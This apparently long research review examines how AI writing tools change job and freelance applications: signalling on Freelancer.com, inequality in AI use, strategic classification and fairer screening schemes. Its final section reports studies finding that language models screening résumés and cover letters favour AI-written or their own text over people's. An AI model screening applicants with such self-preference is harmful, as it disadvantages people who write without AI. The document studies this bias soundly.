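The relationship between time spent and score reversed when workers used the Bid Writer. Their proposals averaged 11.9 points, and the score fell by about 0.2 points when a worker doubled the time spent on one. In 2024, for example, a client wanted a website for a car finance company. A proposal that took 31 seconds with the Bid Writer scored 14.8, while one that took over two minutes without it scored 10.9.

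It is unclear why more time with the tool was associated with lower scores. Workers may have replaced tailored sentences with their usual sales pitch, or spent longest on jobs for which the tool had written a poor draft. The extra time may still have helped, since Cui and colleagues found that longer editing was associated with more offers. The score therefore probably leaves out something that clients care about.

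Employers valued effort in applications because it predicted good work. Among 8,185 workers hired before ChatGPT, those who had spent twice as long on their application were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, after accounting for price, reputation, country and the proposal itself. Workers whose proposals were one standard deviation better were about 5 points more likely to do so, and accounting for time spent reduced that difference by about 40%.

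In 2024, the time applicants spent on a proposal predicted five-star work almost as well as before, but the proposal's score no longer did. Employers see the proposal but not the time spent on it, so they could no longer judge the effort that still predicted good work. The 2024 sample has only 1,659 hires, however, so a weaker link between score and results could have gone undetected.

### How the model works

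In the model, each worker knows two things that employers don't. One is the worker's ability, *a*. The other is *c*, the lowest pay for which they would do the job, which the paper calls their cost. Each worker chooses a bid *b* and an effort *e* to maximize

*P* × (*b* − *c*) − *e*² / (2 × exp(*a*))

where *P* is the chance of winning, which rises with effort and falls with the bid. The first part is expected profit. The second is the burden of writing, which the worker bears whether or not they win.

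Writing is easier for able workers, which is Spence's condition for a signal. They therefore put in more effort and usually send better proposals, although luck also affects a proposal's score. Employers cannot see effort, but in equilibrium they know how ability and scores are related, so they can estimate each applicant's ability from the proposal. They then hire the applicant with the best mix of estimated ability, price and visible characteristics, allowing for some personal taste.

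Galdin and Silbert infer workers' hidden traits from their choices. In this market, a $1 higher bid reduced a worker's chance of winning by about 1%. A profit-maximizing worker should therefore bid about $100 above their cost, because beyond that point the lower chance of winning outweighs the gain from each extra dollar. A bid of $150 thus implies a cost of about $50.

In the model, a worker's ability is estimated from the time they spend writing. If another minute of writing would benefit two workers equally but one stops sooner, that worker is inferred to find writing more of a burden and to be less able.

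By these estimates, employers would pay $52 more for a worker whose ability is one standard deviation higher. The correlation between score and ability was 0.55. Squaring it gives 0.30, the measure used in the model by Cowgill and colleagues, so proposals accounted for about 30% of the variation in ability. Visible characteristics such as reputation and country accounted for only 3%.

### Is it really ability?

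In the model, "ability" means whatever makes a person willing to spend longer on an application, which could include having free time that day. Nobody tested these workers' coding, but the estimates do predict performance. Among hired workers with similar prices, reputations and countries, those with one standard deviation more estimated ability were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating.

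The cost estimates are less reliable, because they imply that over a quarter of workers would have paid to do the job. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to the value of a first review, which helps a worker win later jobs but is not in their model.

The simulation depends partly on a correlation of 0.19 between ability and cost, meaning that abler workers tend to need higher pay. The model infers cost mainly from bids and ability mainly from time, so the correlation largely reflects that workers who spent longer also asked for more. Job size might explain this more simply, since budgets ranged from $30 to $250, and a bigger job has more to read and justifies a higher bid. The model treats all the jobs as alike, so it may attribute some differences between jobs to differences between workers.

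### The market without informative letters

In the simulated market, writing takes no effort and proposals reveal nothing. Workers choose only a price, and employers judge ability from reputation, country and arrival time. Everything else, including the number of applicants, stays as it was before ChatGPT.

Workers' chances change as follows, where "cheap" and "expensive" mean the fifths of workers with the lowest and highest costs.

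| | Cheap workers | Expensive workers |
|---|---|---|
| Ablest fifth | −15% | −24% |
| Least able fifth | +14% | +39% |

Able, expensive workers lose most because they relied on their proposals to justify their prices. Able workers who can bid low lose less because they can still compete on price. The least able, most expensive workers gain 39%, but from such a low starting point that few of them find work even then.

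Newcomers' chances of being hired fall by 6.7%, while those of workers with the best reputations rise by 2.2%. Although simulated, this is the most direct estimate available of the harm to newcomers. The paper's data also show how much newcomers had depended on effort. Newcomers from South Asia who applied within five minutes of a job being posted spent an average of 2.1 minutes on their applications, about twice as long as the workers there with the best reputations, and still scored lower.

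The average winning bid falls from $108 to $103, and employers fill 1.5% fewer jobs. As the first section reported, workers end up 4% worse off and employers gain less than 1%, so their combined benefit falls by about 1%. The drop is small because employers already received well over half of the benefits from this market, and the amount they receive hardly changes.

### Why employers barely lose

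Employers can hire weaker workers and be no worse off. Suppose a client can choose between one able worker, whose work the client values at $150, and several less able workers, whose work the client values at $110 each. The able worker won't do the job for less than $80, and the others won't do it for less than $60.

The less able workers undercut one another until they all ask $60, which would leave the client $50 ahead. If the client can recognize the able worker, that worker can charge just under $100 and still be the better deal. But when the client can't tell who is able, and doesn't take a high price as proof of ability, the able worker has to compete on price, can't match $60 and loses the job.

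| | Client can recognize ability | Client cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the job | Able worker | Less able worker |
| Price | $100 | $60 |
| Client's gain | $50 | $50 |
| Worker's gain | $20 | $0 |

The client gets worse work at a lower price and is as well off as before. The able worker used to be paid for the extra value of better work, and so bears the loss. The simulation gives a similar result because this market also has many workers competing for each job. Employers pay about $5 less per hire, so if they are roughly as well off as before, the workers they hire must be worth about $5 less to them.

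This protection works only if prices can fall. If the client in the example had to pay a fixed $90, hiring the less able worker would cut the client's gain from $60 to $20. Many employers advertise a set salary, and a funder that awards $1 million grants will not pay less because the winning team is weaker. Such employers and funders would bear much more of the loss than clients do on Freelancer.com.

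The simulation also leaves out the time employers spend reading and any losses they suffer from still trusting letters that are no longer informative.

### Comparing the simulation with what happened

The real average winning bid fell from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 afterwards, almost the same drop as in the simulation. But the simulation kept the number of applicants constant, while the real number more than doubled, which by itself should push prices down. Bids overall also fell by about 4%. The close match may therefore be partly a coincidence.

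The share of awarded jobs that went to a lowest bidder fell from 24% to 16%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that workers now compete more on price, because any one applicant is less likely to win when there are more rivals. If employers had picked at random from the proposals they looked at, a single lowest bidder would have won about 8% of jobs before and 6% after. Lowest bidders won nearly three times as often as that in both periods, though the comparison is rough because several workers can tie for the lowest bid.

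An extra dollar on a bid also put employers off about as much in 2024 as it had before ChatGPT. This fits the model, in which employers hire cheaper workers because they have less reason to pay extra for any particular worker, not because they care more about money.

The central prediction, that weaker workers get more of the jobs, is the hardest to check. The method infers ability from effort, which requires a market where letters still work as signals, so the researchers couldn't apply it to the later data. The job completion rate was 99% of its earlier level, but this is little evidence either way, because a $5 drop in the value of the average hire is only a tenth of a standard deviation of ability and would reduce five-star completions by less than one percentage point.

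The simulation also describes a complete loss of information from letters. That had not happened by mid-2024, when employers would still pay $15 more for an applicant whose tailoring score was one standard deviation higher. The effects at that time were therefore probably smaller than the simulated ones, but perhaps not by much, because the score had stopped predicting good work and employers may have been paying for tailoring partly out of habit. Tools have improved since then, which should bring the market closer to the simulated one, unless employers have found other ways to judge applicants.

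### Price and credentials on Upwork

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) uses later data from Upwork, another large freelance marketplace. It covers 2.26 million contracts that 49,610 workers completed between January 2021 and March 2026. The researchers could see workers' profiles but not their proposals, so the study examines whether clients also changed how they treat more durable information, such as education, past jobs and reviews.

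For each quarter, they used a worker's self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly rate to predict how many contracts the worker would win. They then calculated how much each factor raised or lowered the prediction. They also compared job categories by their exposure to AI, meaning the share of tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less. Translation scores 0.80, web development 0.31 and software development 0.05.

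After ChatGPT's release, the combined importance of the first three kinds fell by 7.8% in the most exposed categories relative to an unexposed one, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%. Over the last four quarters, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%. For web developers, the paper's straight-line assumption implies a fall of only about 3%, so the results are more informative about translators than about the coders on Freelancer.com.

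The 7.8% figure is also hard to interpret because a profile shows its owner's occupation. If clients buy fewer translations, translators' profiles will predict fewer contracts, and the method will count this as a decline in the importance of profiles, even if clients choose among translators exactly as before. Demand in the most exposed categories did fall, by about 7%. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the overall decline follows from lower demand and emphasize the contrast with price. But it is much harder to infer a person's occupation from an hourly rate than from a profile, so falling demand could explain part of the contrast too.

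Their second test compares workers within the market. The gap in contracts between workers with strong and weak profiles narrowed by 6.2% more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones, and by 10.3% more over the last four quarters. In those quarters, demand also moved by 7.9% towards cheaper workers. The workers who lost ground, those with strong profiles and those with high prices, had been busier to begin with. A general fall in demand could narrow the gaps by itself, because it takes more contracts from busy workers than from those who already had none.

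The evidence is even weaker when judged by the number of job categories rather than the number of workers. When the researchers randomly shuffled the exposure scores among categories, 17% of the shuffles produced a late change in the profile gap at least as large as the real one, and 12% produced a late change in price at least as large. Only 0.5% did both, so the combined pattern is less likely to be due to chance.

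Siddiq and Zhang attribute the pattern to AI making different workers' output more alike, which gives clients less reason to pay for a strong background. If AI lets a weaker worker do the job nearly as well, hiring that worker at a lower price is a sensible choice. Losing a signal is different, because clients who can't recognize good workers get worse work. The Freelancer.com simulation holds workers' productivity at its level before ChatGPT, so it would overstate the harm if coding tools have since helped weaker programmers catch up.

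Neither study can show how much of each is happening. The rising value of reputation on Freelancer.com suggests that in 2024 clients there still cared whom they hired.

### Reconciling the results with the 2021 experiment

In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, a grammar checker raised newcomers' chances of finding work by 8%. In the simulation, newcomers' chances fall by nearly 7% when writing takes little effort. These results are compatible because the studies examine different texts and tools and make different comparisons.

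The checker worked only on reusable profiles. On Freelancer.com, the Bid Writer wrote the job-specific letters that employers had relied on to see who had made an effort.

On Galdin and Silbert's nine criteria, one standard deviation more tailoring was worth as much to a worker before ChatGPT as a $27 price cut, while the same improvement in general quality was worth about $7. A grammar checker can improve only general quality. The paper's text describes employers' response to general quality as statistically insignificant, but the estimate behind the $7 figure is about seven times its standard error. Employers on Freelancer.com therefore seem to have rewarded clear, professional writing slightly, which is consistent with the modest gain in the 2021 experiment.

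*Labor market signals* reports similar evidence for general-purpose AI. In its two field experiments, language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not increase interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standardized sections that had little influence on recruiters. The Bid Writer, by contrast, made letters more tailored to the job.

The studies also compare different things. Wiles and colleagues compared people with and without the tool, while employers judged profiles as they always had. The simulation compares a whole market where letters are informative with one where they aren't, after employers have adjusted. A text generator could easily do well in the first comparison and badly in the second.

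A grammar checker might do well in both. If it only makes true records easier to read, employers have no reason to stop trusting profiles even if everyone uses it. Nobody has tested this by giving a checker to an entire market. The ratings in the 2021 experiment were also too imprecise to show whether the extra hires were as good as the rest.

The signalling view therefore has better support for job-specific letters. Employers paid more to hire applicants who tailored their letters, and tailoring predicted good work until software could do it. The clarity view remains plausible for résumés and profiles, which are mostly facts that employers can check.

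## Unequal access, use and skill

Most studies so far compare people who have a writing tool with people who don't, as if the two groups were otherwise alike. In practice, people with more money and education use AI more, so it could add to their existing advantages. But weak writers have more to gain from it, so it could also help them catch up.

Who gains and who loses depends on three gaps between groups: who can get a tool (the access gap), who uses it (the use gap), and how much each use helps (the skill gap). All three appeared with the AI Bid Writer that Cui and colleagues studied. Free members couldn't get it, many paying members never tried it, and stronger writers spent longer improving its drafts.

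### Who uses AI

For the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 whether they ever use a chatbot. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* gives the share of people, by education, who reported AI use in their household in June 2025.

| Groups compared | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, middle and upper family income | 41%, 49%, 66% | Gottfried and colleagues |
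| High-school diploma, some college, bachelor's degree | 46%, 56%, 75% | USAFacts |
| Ages 18–29, 30–49, 50–64, 65 and over | 66%, 61%, 42%, 23% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Men, women | 50%, 47% | Gottfried and colleagues |

These figures include retired people and others who aren't applying for anything. The age gap looks much smaller among people with jobs. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 34% of workers under 50 and 29% of those 50 and older used AI to write communications, documentation or instructions.

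Applicants also compete mainly with people who want the same kind of job. In South Korea, where 63.5% of workers have used generative AI, use rises with income and education. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) suggests that high earners use it more because they tend to have office jobs, where AI is most useful. If so, a warehouse worker who has never used a chatbot may mostly compete with people who haven't either, in which case national figures overstate the disadvantage.

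Most Americans who don't use chatbots seem to have chosen not to. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than a third gave not knowing how to use them. Cost was not among the five reasons the survey offered, so it can't show how many people are put off by the price. People with no general interest in chatbots might also try one when they need a job.

The gap between men and women has narrowed, at least in whether they use AI. Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) found in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* that women used generative AI less than men across regions, sectors and occupations, even when both had equal access. eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* puts the difference at about 20%. But among ChatGPT users whose names suggest their sex, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in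 July 2025, according to Search Engine Land.

Men still use chatbots more often. In the Pew survey, 27% of men and 20% of women used one daily, and 22% of men and 15% of women felt very or extremely confident with one. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) found a larger difference among people aged 25 to 34, with 38% of men and 26% of women reporting frequent personal use. An applicant can write a letter with AI without using it every day, so these differences would matter mainly if practice leads to better letters.

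*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI and Harvard, estimates that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Use grew about four times as fast in low-income countries as in high-income ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean that poorer countries are catching up. If use doubles from 2% to 4% in one country and rises from 30% to 45% in another, the first is growing faster but has fallen further behind.

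Surveys of jobseekers are less detailed. *The Resume Report 2026* (Kurtuy, 2026), a survey of 2,000 American adults by a company that sells résumé tools, found that 42.6% had used AI the last time they updated their résumé. In a SurveyMonkey (2026) survey, 34% of students said they used AI for résumés and 31% for cover letters.

General use may also be a poor guide to who uses AI for applications. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that younger, richer and more educated people were especially likely to have a chatbot write messages to others, but not necessarily more likely to use chatbots overall. Applications are also messages to others, so the gap in AI use could be wider for applications than in the table.

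### Two groups competing for ten places

Suppose 50 people in group A and 50 in group B compete for 10 places. Unassisted applications have a strength of 1.0 in group A and 0.7 in group B, perhaps because group B is writing in a second language. AI brings anyone's application up to 1.2. An applicant's chance of success is

10 × own strength / total strength of all 100 applications

Now suppose that 80% of group A and 40% of group B use AI.

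| Situation | Group A's success rate | Group B's success rate | Unassisted members of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 11.8% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 80% of A and 40% of B use it | 11.3% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Same, but AI brings B only to 1.0 | 11.7% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Same, but A's paid tool reaches 1.4 | 11.9% | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| Everyone uses it and reaches 1.2 | 10% | 10% | – |

In the second row, the gap between the groups narrows from 3.5 percentage points to 2.5, even though group A uses AI twice as much. But the 30 members of group B who don't use AI were already the worst placed, and their chances fall from 8.2% to 6.8%.

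Only the 20 members of B who use AI gain, with their chances rising to 11.7%. Together they win about 0.7 more places, including more than 0.4 that would otherwise have gone to other members of B. Even the members of A who use AI do very slightly worse than before, because they already wrote well and now face more strong rivals. An employer or regulator who looks only at group averages would see progress and miss the losses within group B.

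Group B would have to use AI far less than group A for the gap between them to widen. AI makes a group B application 71% stronger but a group A application only 20% stronger, so the gap narrows as long as group B's rate of use is more than 28% of group A's. In the American surveys, lower-income adults use AI at about 62% of the rate of upper-income adults, and the figure is the same for people with only a high-school diploma compared with graduates.

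If two groups write equally well without AI, as men and women might, the group that uses AI less has a lower success rate, but the difference is small. For example, if everyone's unassisted strength is 1.0, and 50% of one group and 40% of the other use AI, their success rates are 10.1% and 9.9%.

The third and fourth rows show how the other gaps could cancel out group B's progress. If B's members get weaker results from AI, or if group A can pay for a better tool, the groups end up about as far apart as they started. The members of B who don't use AI lose in both cases.

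### Who gets more out of each use

How much AI helps an applicant depends on how much their writing can improve and how well they use the tool. Someone with little education may have more to gain because they write worse, but may also benefit less because they give the tool poorer instructions.

An experiment in Argentina suggests that room to improve matters more (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*). Between September and November 2025, 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 received an email from an imaginary boss and several sources of information. They had to work out what was wrong with the business and write a reply proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and good replies could earn up to about $18 in gift cards.

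Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the others. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the more educated group would score higher than about 71% of the less educated group. With AI, the gap fell to 0.139 standard deviations. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.83.

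In the chat logs, both groups got a lot of help, but more educated people wrote more detailed prompts and organized the work somewhat better, which may explain why some of the gap remained. Experience with the technology may matter too. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that in Italy the range of things people did with chatbots differed clearly by age, sex and training in language technology, but only slightly by education.

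The Argentine participants then answered questions about the same business problem without AI, much as applicants might in an interview after a written application. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't, but they were still 0.2 standard deviations behind more educated people who had used it. People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies whether or not they made much effort themselves, but only those who had made an effort did much better on the follow-up questions. An applicant who lets AI do all the thinking may therefore get an interview and then do badly in it.

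The experiment tested email replies to a boss, not job applications, and its participants weren't competing for places. Weak performers also don't always gain more. Cruces and colleagues cite a university debating contest in which more able participants benefited more from AI, and a Kenyan experiment in which AI business advice helped strong entrepreneurs and harmed weak ones. Writing an application letter seems closer to the email task than to running a business, because the applicant can submit what the AI writes without having to act on advice.

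### Do paid tools still win more?

A free tool removes much of the access gap only if it works about as well as the paid ones. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) had eight models rewrite résumés for each of two jobs, using 50 people in the right occupation and 50 in a different one. They scored the results with Resume Matcher, an open-source program that compares the words in a résumé with those in a job advertisement.

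Newer and more expensive models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised résumé scores the most. For one job, they made the unqualified people's résumés score as well as the qualified people's original ones. GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model, did little more than reorganize the text.

The researchers then simulated hiring with 520 real résumés, giving a random half of the applicants GPT-4o and the other half a weaker model or none. Qualified applicants with GPT-4o were 9 percentage points more likely than those with GPT-3.5 to pass the screen for a manager's job, and 15 points more likely for a designer's. Compared with GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI offered for free at the time, the advantage was 4 points for the manager's job and zero for the designer's. GPT-4o-mini had replaced GPT-3.5 as the free model, so that upgrade removed most of the advantage.

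The scoring program only compares words, and a recruiter may judge the writing differently. Free models have also improved since early 2025, so better prose alone is probably a weak reason to pay for a tool in late 2026. Cohen and colleagues warn that the gap could return if companies keep much better models for paying customers.

Paying for AI tools may now help applicants more with the number of applications than with their quality. Suppose one person sends 20 careful applications, each with a 2% chance of success, and another pays about $20 for a bot that sends 200, each with a 1% chance. If the outcomes are independent, the first person has a 33% chance of at least one success and the second has an 87% chance. Assuming independence overstates the bot's advantage, since an applicant who is wrong for one job is often wrong for similar ones. But a bot could be worth the money even if its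 letters are worse than a free chatbot's.

### Unequal ability to game a screen

Computer scientists had studied unequal help with applications before ChatGPT as part of strategic classification, the study of what happens when an employer sorts people by a score they can raise by spending money or effort.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) model this inequality in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. The employer announces a cutoff, and applicants then decide whether to raise their scores to reach it. Raising a score is harder for members of group B than for members of group A. The employer knows this but has to use the same cutoff for everyone.

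For example, suppose that anyone whose true score is at least 50 is qualified. Members of group A can add up to 20 points to their scores before the effort or expense outweighs the value of the job, and members of group B can add up to 10. A cutoff of 70 would admit only the qualified members of A, and a cutoff of 60 would admit only the qualified members of B, without rejecting any of them. If the employer chooses 65, unqualified members of A with true scores of at least 45 get in, while qualified members of B with true scores below 55 don't.

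Any cutoff between 60 and 70 gives errors in the same direction, and any cutoff outside that range is worse for the employer. Hu and colleagues prove the general version. If *c* is a group's cost of reaching a given score, *t* is the true score that makes someone qualified, and the job is worth 1, the cutoff that sorts that group perfectly is

*c*⁻¹(*c*(*t*) + 1)

This is the highest score that a barely qualified person would find worth reaching. A sensible employer sets its cutoff between that score for group A and that score for group B, so its only mistakes are accepting unqualified members of A and rejecting qualified members of B.

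AI could reduce these mistakes by making it easy for everyone to write well. If both groups could add 20 points, a cutoff of 70 would sort everyone correctly. But if AI let members of A add 30 points while members of B could still add only 10, the range of true scores in which the employer makes mistakes would double from 10 points to 20.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) examines how much effort qualified people need to get accepted. Suppose qualified members of group A need two hours on average and those of group B need four, a gap of two hours. If the employer raises the cutoff to keep out people gaming it, so that A needs three hours and B needs six, the gap grows to three. The paper proves that employers who become more accurate in this way always increase the burden on qualified people, and that a higher cutoff never narrows the gap.

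The burden can also be unequal when everyone faces the same costs. In one of the paper's examples, an employer treats grammatical errors as a sign of carelessness. Non-native speakers make more errors even when they are careful, so the employer underrates them. A grammar checker would help.

### Why free help can backfire

Hu and colleagues found cases where giving group B free help harms both groups. In one example, rescaled here to run from 0 to 100, the employer starts with a cutoff of about 40, which sorts group B perfectly but lets in some unqualified members of group A. The employer then offers to pay 44% of group B's costs, which makes it worthwhile to raise the cutoff to about 55.

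Only the employer gains. Unqualified members of A no longer get in, and the qualified ones have to spend more to reach the new cutoff. Some qualified members of B miss out, and even those who get in spend more than before, because the higher cutoff outweighs the subsidy.

The example shows only that this can happen. An employer can avoid it by keeping the old standard when it offers help. But if free AI tools improve other people's applications and employers respond by demanding more polish, applicants who still write alone could fall further below the cutoff.

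These models only partly fit job applications, because applicants rarely know the cutoff and because, in the models, added points have no value to the employer. On the clarity view, some added points are useful to the employer because they come from making a true record easier to read.

### The "two tickets" scheme

Cohen and colleagues propose that employers use AI to give every applicant the same help. The employer would rewrite each résumé with its own model, score the original and the rewrite, and accept the applicant if either passes the cutoff.

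For example, suppose that when a qualified applicant's original résumé would fail, group A's tool gets it past the cutoff 60% of the time, group B's tool 20% and the employer's tool 50%. In ordinary hiring, these applicants succeed 60% of the time in group A and 20% in group B, a gap of 40 points. With two tickets, an applicant fails only if both versions of the résumé fail. Group A's success rate rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, and group B's to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, which halves the gap to 20 points.

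The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the scheme never widens the gap between the groups and never lowers the share of qualified applicants accepted from either group. It also lets in no unqualified applicants. The employer doesn't need to know who used AI or who belongs to which group.

This result depends on several assumptions. The two groups must have equally good records, and group A's tool must be at least as good as group B's for every résumé. AI must change a résumé's style but not its facts, and the applicant's original style must have no effect on the AI-written version. Applicants must also know which version of their résumé will score higher, and using AI must cost them nothing.

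The proof also requires the cutoff to stay the same. The model's employer wants to accept as many qualified people as possible without accepting any unqualified ones. If the employer's tool is no better than group A's, the old cutoff still works, because it already keeps out unqualified people who used the best tool. A stronger tool might lift some unqualified applicants' résumés above the cutoff. The employer would then have to raise it, and the proof would no longer apply.

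The paper also proves that as the rewrite is repeated more and more times, the result stops depending on which tool the applicant had, provided the employer's tool is at least as good as group A's. An employer can meet both conditions only by matching the best tool that applicants use, which would be hard as new models keep coming out. In the researchers' tests, a second rewrite by the same model changed little, so extra rounds may help less than the theory suggests.

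In the simulation with 520 résumés, the employer and the advantaged half of applicants both used GPT-4o. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely qualified applicants in that half were to pass.

| What the other half had | Manager, ordinary | Manager, two tickets | Designer, ordinary | Designer, two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
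| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

The scheme helped most when the other half had no AI. In that case, it also raised the share of all qualified designers who passed from 22% to 38%. For the manager's job, the share rose only from 11% to 14%, so the fairer screen still rejected most qualified people. The scheme made little difference when everyone had a decent free model.

A real employer would also have to make sure that its model didn't invent qualifications. The researchers told the models not to add facts and found no made-up facts in the rewrites they checked, but they didn't check them all. An applicant could reasonably object to losing or winning a job because of a claim that the employer's software made up.

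The scheme also assumes that employers learn nothing useful from writing style. That is more plausible for a résumé than for a job-specific letter. On Freelancer.com before ChatGPT, tailored letters predicted good work, and a client who had a model rewrite every proposal would have hidden which workers had read the job post carefully.

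## How human and AI readers treat AI-written text

How much AI helps an applicant depends on who reads the application. In the spring 2024 experiment reported in *Labor market signals*, company recruiters and ChatGPT graded the same cover letters. ChatGPT consistently gave higher marks to the letters it had helped write, without being told which they were. The recruiters also graded those letters slightly higher, but were not clearly more likely to want to interview the people who sent them.

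Many employers now use software to screen applications first. In a late 2025 Greenhouse survey of 665 American recruiters and hiring managers, more than half had handed most screening to AI or an applicant tracking system, according to HR Dive. That figure includes users of older systems that mostly match keywords, so the share using language models to read applications was probably smaller.

### Two versions of the same résumé

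In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether language models favour their own writing when they screen résumés, a tendency called self-preference. They removed the short summary from the top of 2,245 résumés that people in 24 occupations had written before language models were common. Nine models then read the rest of each résumé and wrote a new summary of about 32 to 84 words.

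Each model then compared its own summaries with the originals and picked the stronger one in each pair. It received only the two summaries, in random order, with no job advertisement. Both described the same person and record, so the choice could depend only on the writing.

The paper measures bias in two ways. The first, statistical parity, is the share of pairs in which the model picks its own version minus the share in which it picks the person's. A model that picks its own version in 75 of 100 pairs has a bias of 50%. But the AI version may be better written. If it were better in 80 of 100 pairs, a perfect judge would pick it 80 times and have a bias of 60% without favouring either writer.

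The second measure, equal opportunity, is the chance that the model picks its own version when that version is better, minus the chance that it picks the person's version when the person's is better. A perfect judge scores zero. A judge that always picks its own version when that is better, but picks the person's version only a quarter of the time when the person's is better, scores 75%.

Since nobody can observe quality directly, Xu and colleagues mainly estimated the second measure with a regression that adjusts for length, tone, word choice and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The bias is then

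(*k* − 1) / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the odds that the model picks its own version when the two summaries are alike on all those features. Odds of ten to one give a bias of 82%.

GPT-4o had a bias of 82%, which means it would pick its own version about 91 times out of 100. The five largest models had biases of 67% to 82%. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, had a bias of 28%, and the two smallest had a bias of 12% or none. The paper describes these gaps as a model being that much "more likely" to choose its own version, which understates them, because a model that picks its own version 91 times and the other 9 times is about ten times as likely to choose its own.

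The adjustment for quality is probably incomplete, because a program that counts long words and pronouns can't easily tell whether a summary is persuasive. The original summaries ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, so some were probably poor. To check this, 18 people judged 30 pairs each, and the three models tested this way often chose their own version even when the human judges preferred the original. Differences in quality therefore can't fully explain the models' preference for their own versions, but three judges per comparison are too few to measure the size of that bias precisely.

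The bias was generally smaller when the models only revised the existing summary instead of writing a new one, but it still exceeded 90% for some models. Applicants who write their own summary and ask a chatbot to tidy it up may therefore get much of the same advantage with an AI reader.

### Self-preference or a shared taste?

A model that prefers its own text to a person's may favour its own writing in particular or AI-written text in general. If each model favours its own writing, an applicant has to guess which one the employer uses, but if models favour any AI-written text, the applicant can use any popular chatbot.

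Xu and colleagues' comparisons between models suggest that much of the bias comes from preferences the models share. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own by 39 percentage points, while DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own to GPT-4o's by only 28 points. Each model in this pair therefore favored its own writing slightly less than the other model did.

Other pairs fit self-preference better. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to LLaMA-3.3-70B's by 69 points, while LLaMA preferred DeepSeek's by only 7. GPT-4o preferred its own to LLaMA's by 45 points, while LLaMA had almost no preference. But LLaMA may just have had weak preferences between AI texts. After the adjustment for quality, only DeepSeek-V3 consistently favoured its own summaries, by 12% against GPT-4o's and 15.5% against LLaMA's. When the researchers used human judgments of quality instead, no model significantly favoured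 itself over another.

These biases are far smaller than the 72% to 82% that the same three models showed against human writing. If GPT-4o strongly prefers its own summaries to people's, and prefers DeepSeek's to its own, it would probably also prefer DeepSeek's to people's. Most of the disadvantage for people who write without AI therefore seems to come from a preference for AI writing that the models share.

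*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), a later study with newer models, had similar results. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored each candidate from 1 to 10 based on the letter alone, the CV alone, or both. The models writing the letters were instructed not to invent credentials, and each candidate's record was the same whichever model wrote the letter.

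On letters alone, the nine readers largely agreed about which models wrote best, with an average rank correlation of 0.63. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.45 and 0.44 points above average, respectively. Letters by Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below average. Newer models did not always do better, as GPT-5-mini's letters scored 0.12 points below average, well behind those of the older GPT-4o-mini.

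When readers also saw the CV, these differences shrank to about a tenth of a point for the best writers, and agreement about the writers fell to 0.27. Self-preference then stood out more. For each of three models, the table shows how far above average candidates scored when that model wrote their letters, first as scored by the model itself and then across all nine readers.

| Writer | Scored by itself | Scored by all nine | Difference |
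|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.22 | +0.10 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.19 | +0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.14 | +0.12 | 0.02 |

These models had the strongest self-preference in the study, but about half or more of each one's apparent self-preference came from qualities in its writing that the other readers also liked. All the differences are also small compared with the gap between strong and weaker candidates, which averaged 2.25 points on CVs alone.

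Pagan and colleagues also found that readers most rewarded letters whose meaning was close to the job advertisement, followed by letters that were easier to read. Measurable features like these explained nearly as much of the remaining variation in scores as knowing which model had written the letter, so models recognizing a hidden signature in their own text can explain little of the difference in scores. AI readers therefore reward roughly what clients on Freelancer.com used to reward, a letter that matches the job, even though any applicant can now get one from a chatbot.

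### The cost of writing alone or choosing the wrong model

Asking a model to choose between two versions of the same person exaggerates the practical effect, because only the style differs. Xu and colleagues therefore also simulated shortlists. For each of 24 occupations, they repeatedly drew five candidates and entered each one twice, once with the original summary and once with a summary written by the screening model. The model then picked four finalists from the ten entries. An unbiased model would pick two of each on average.

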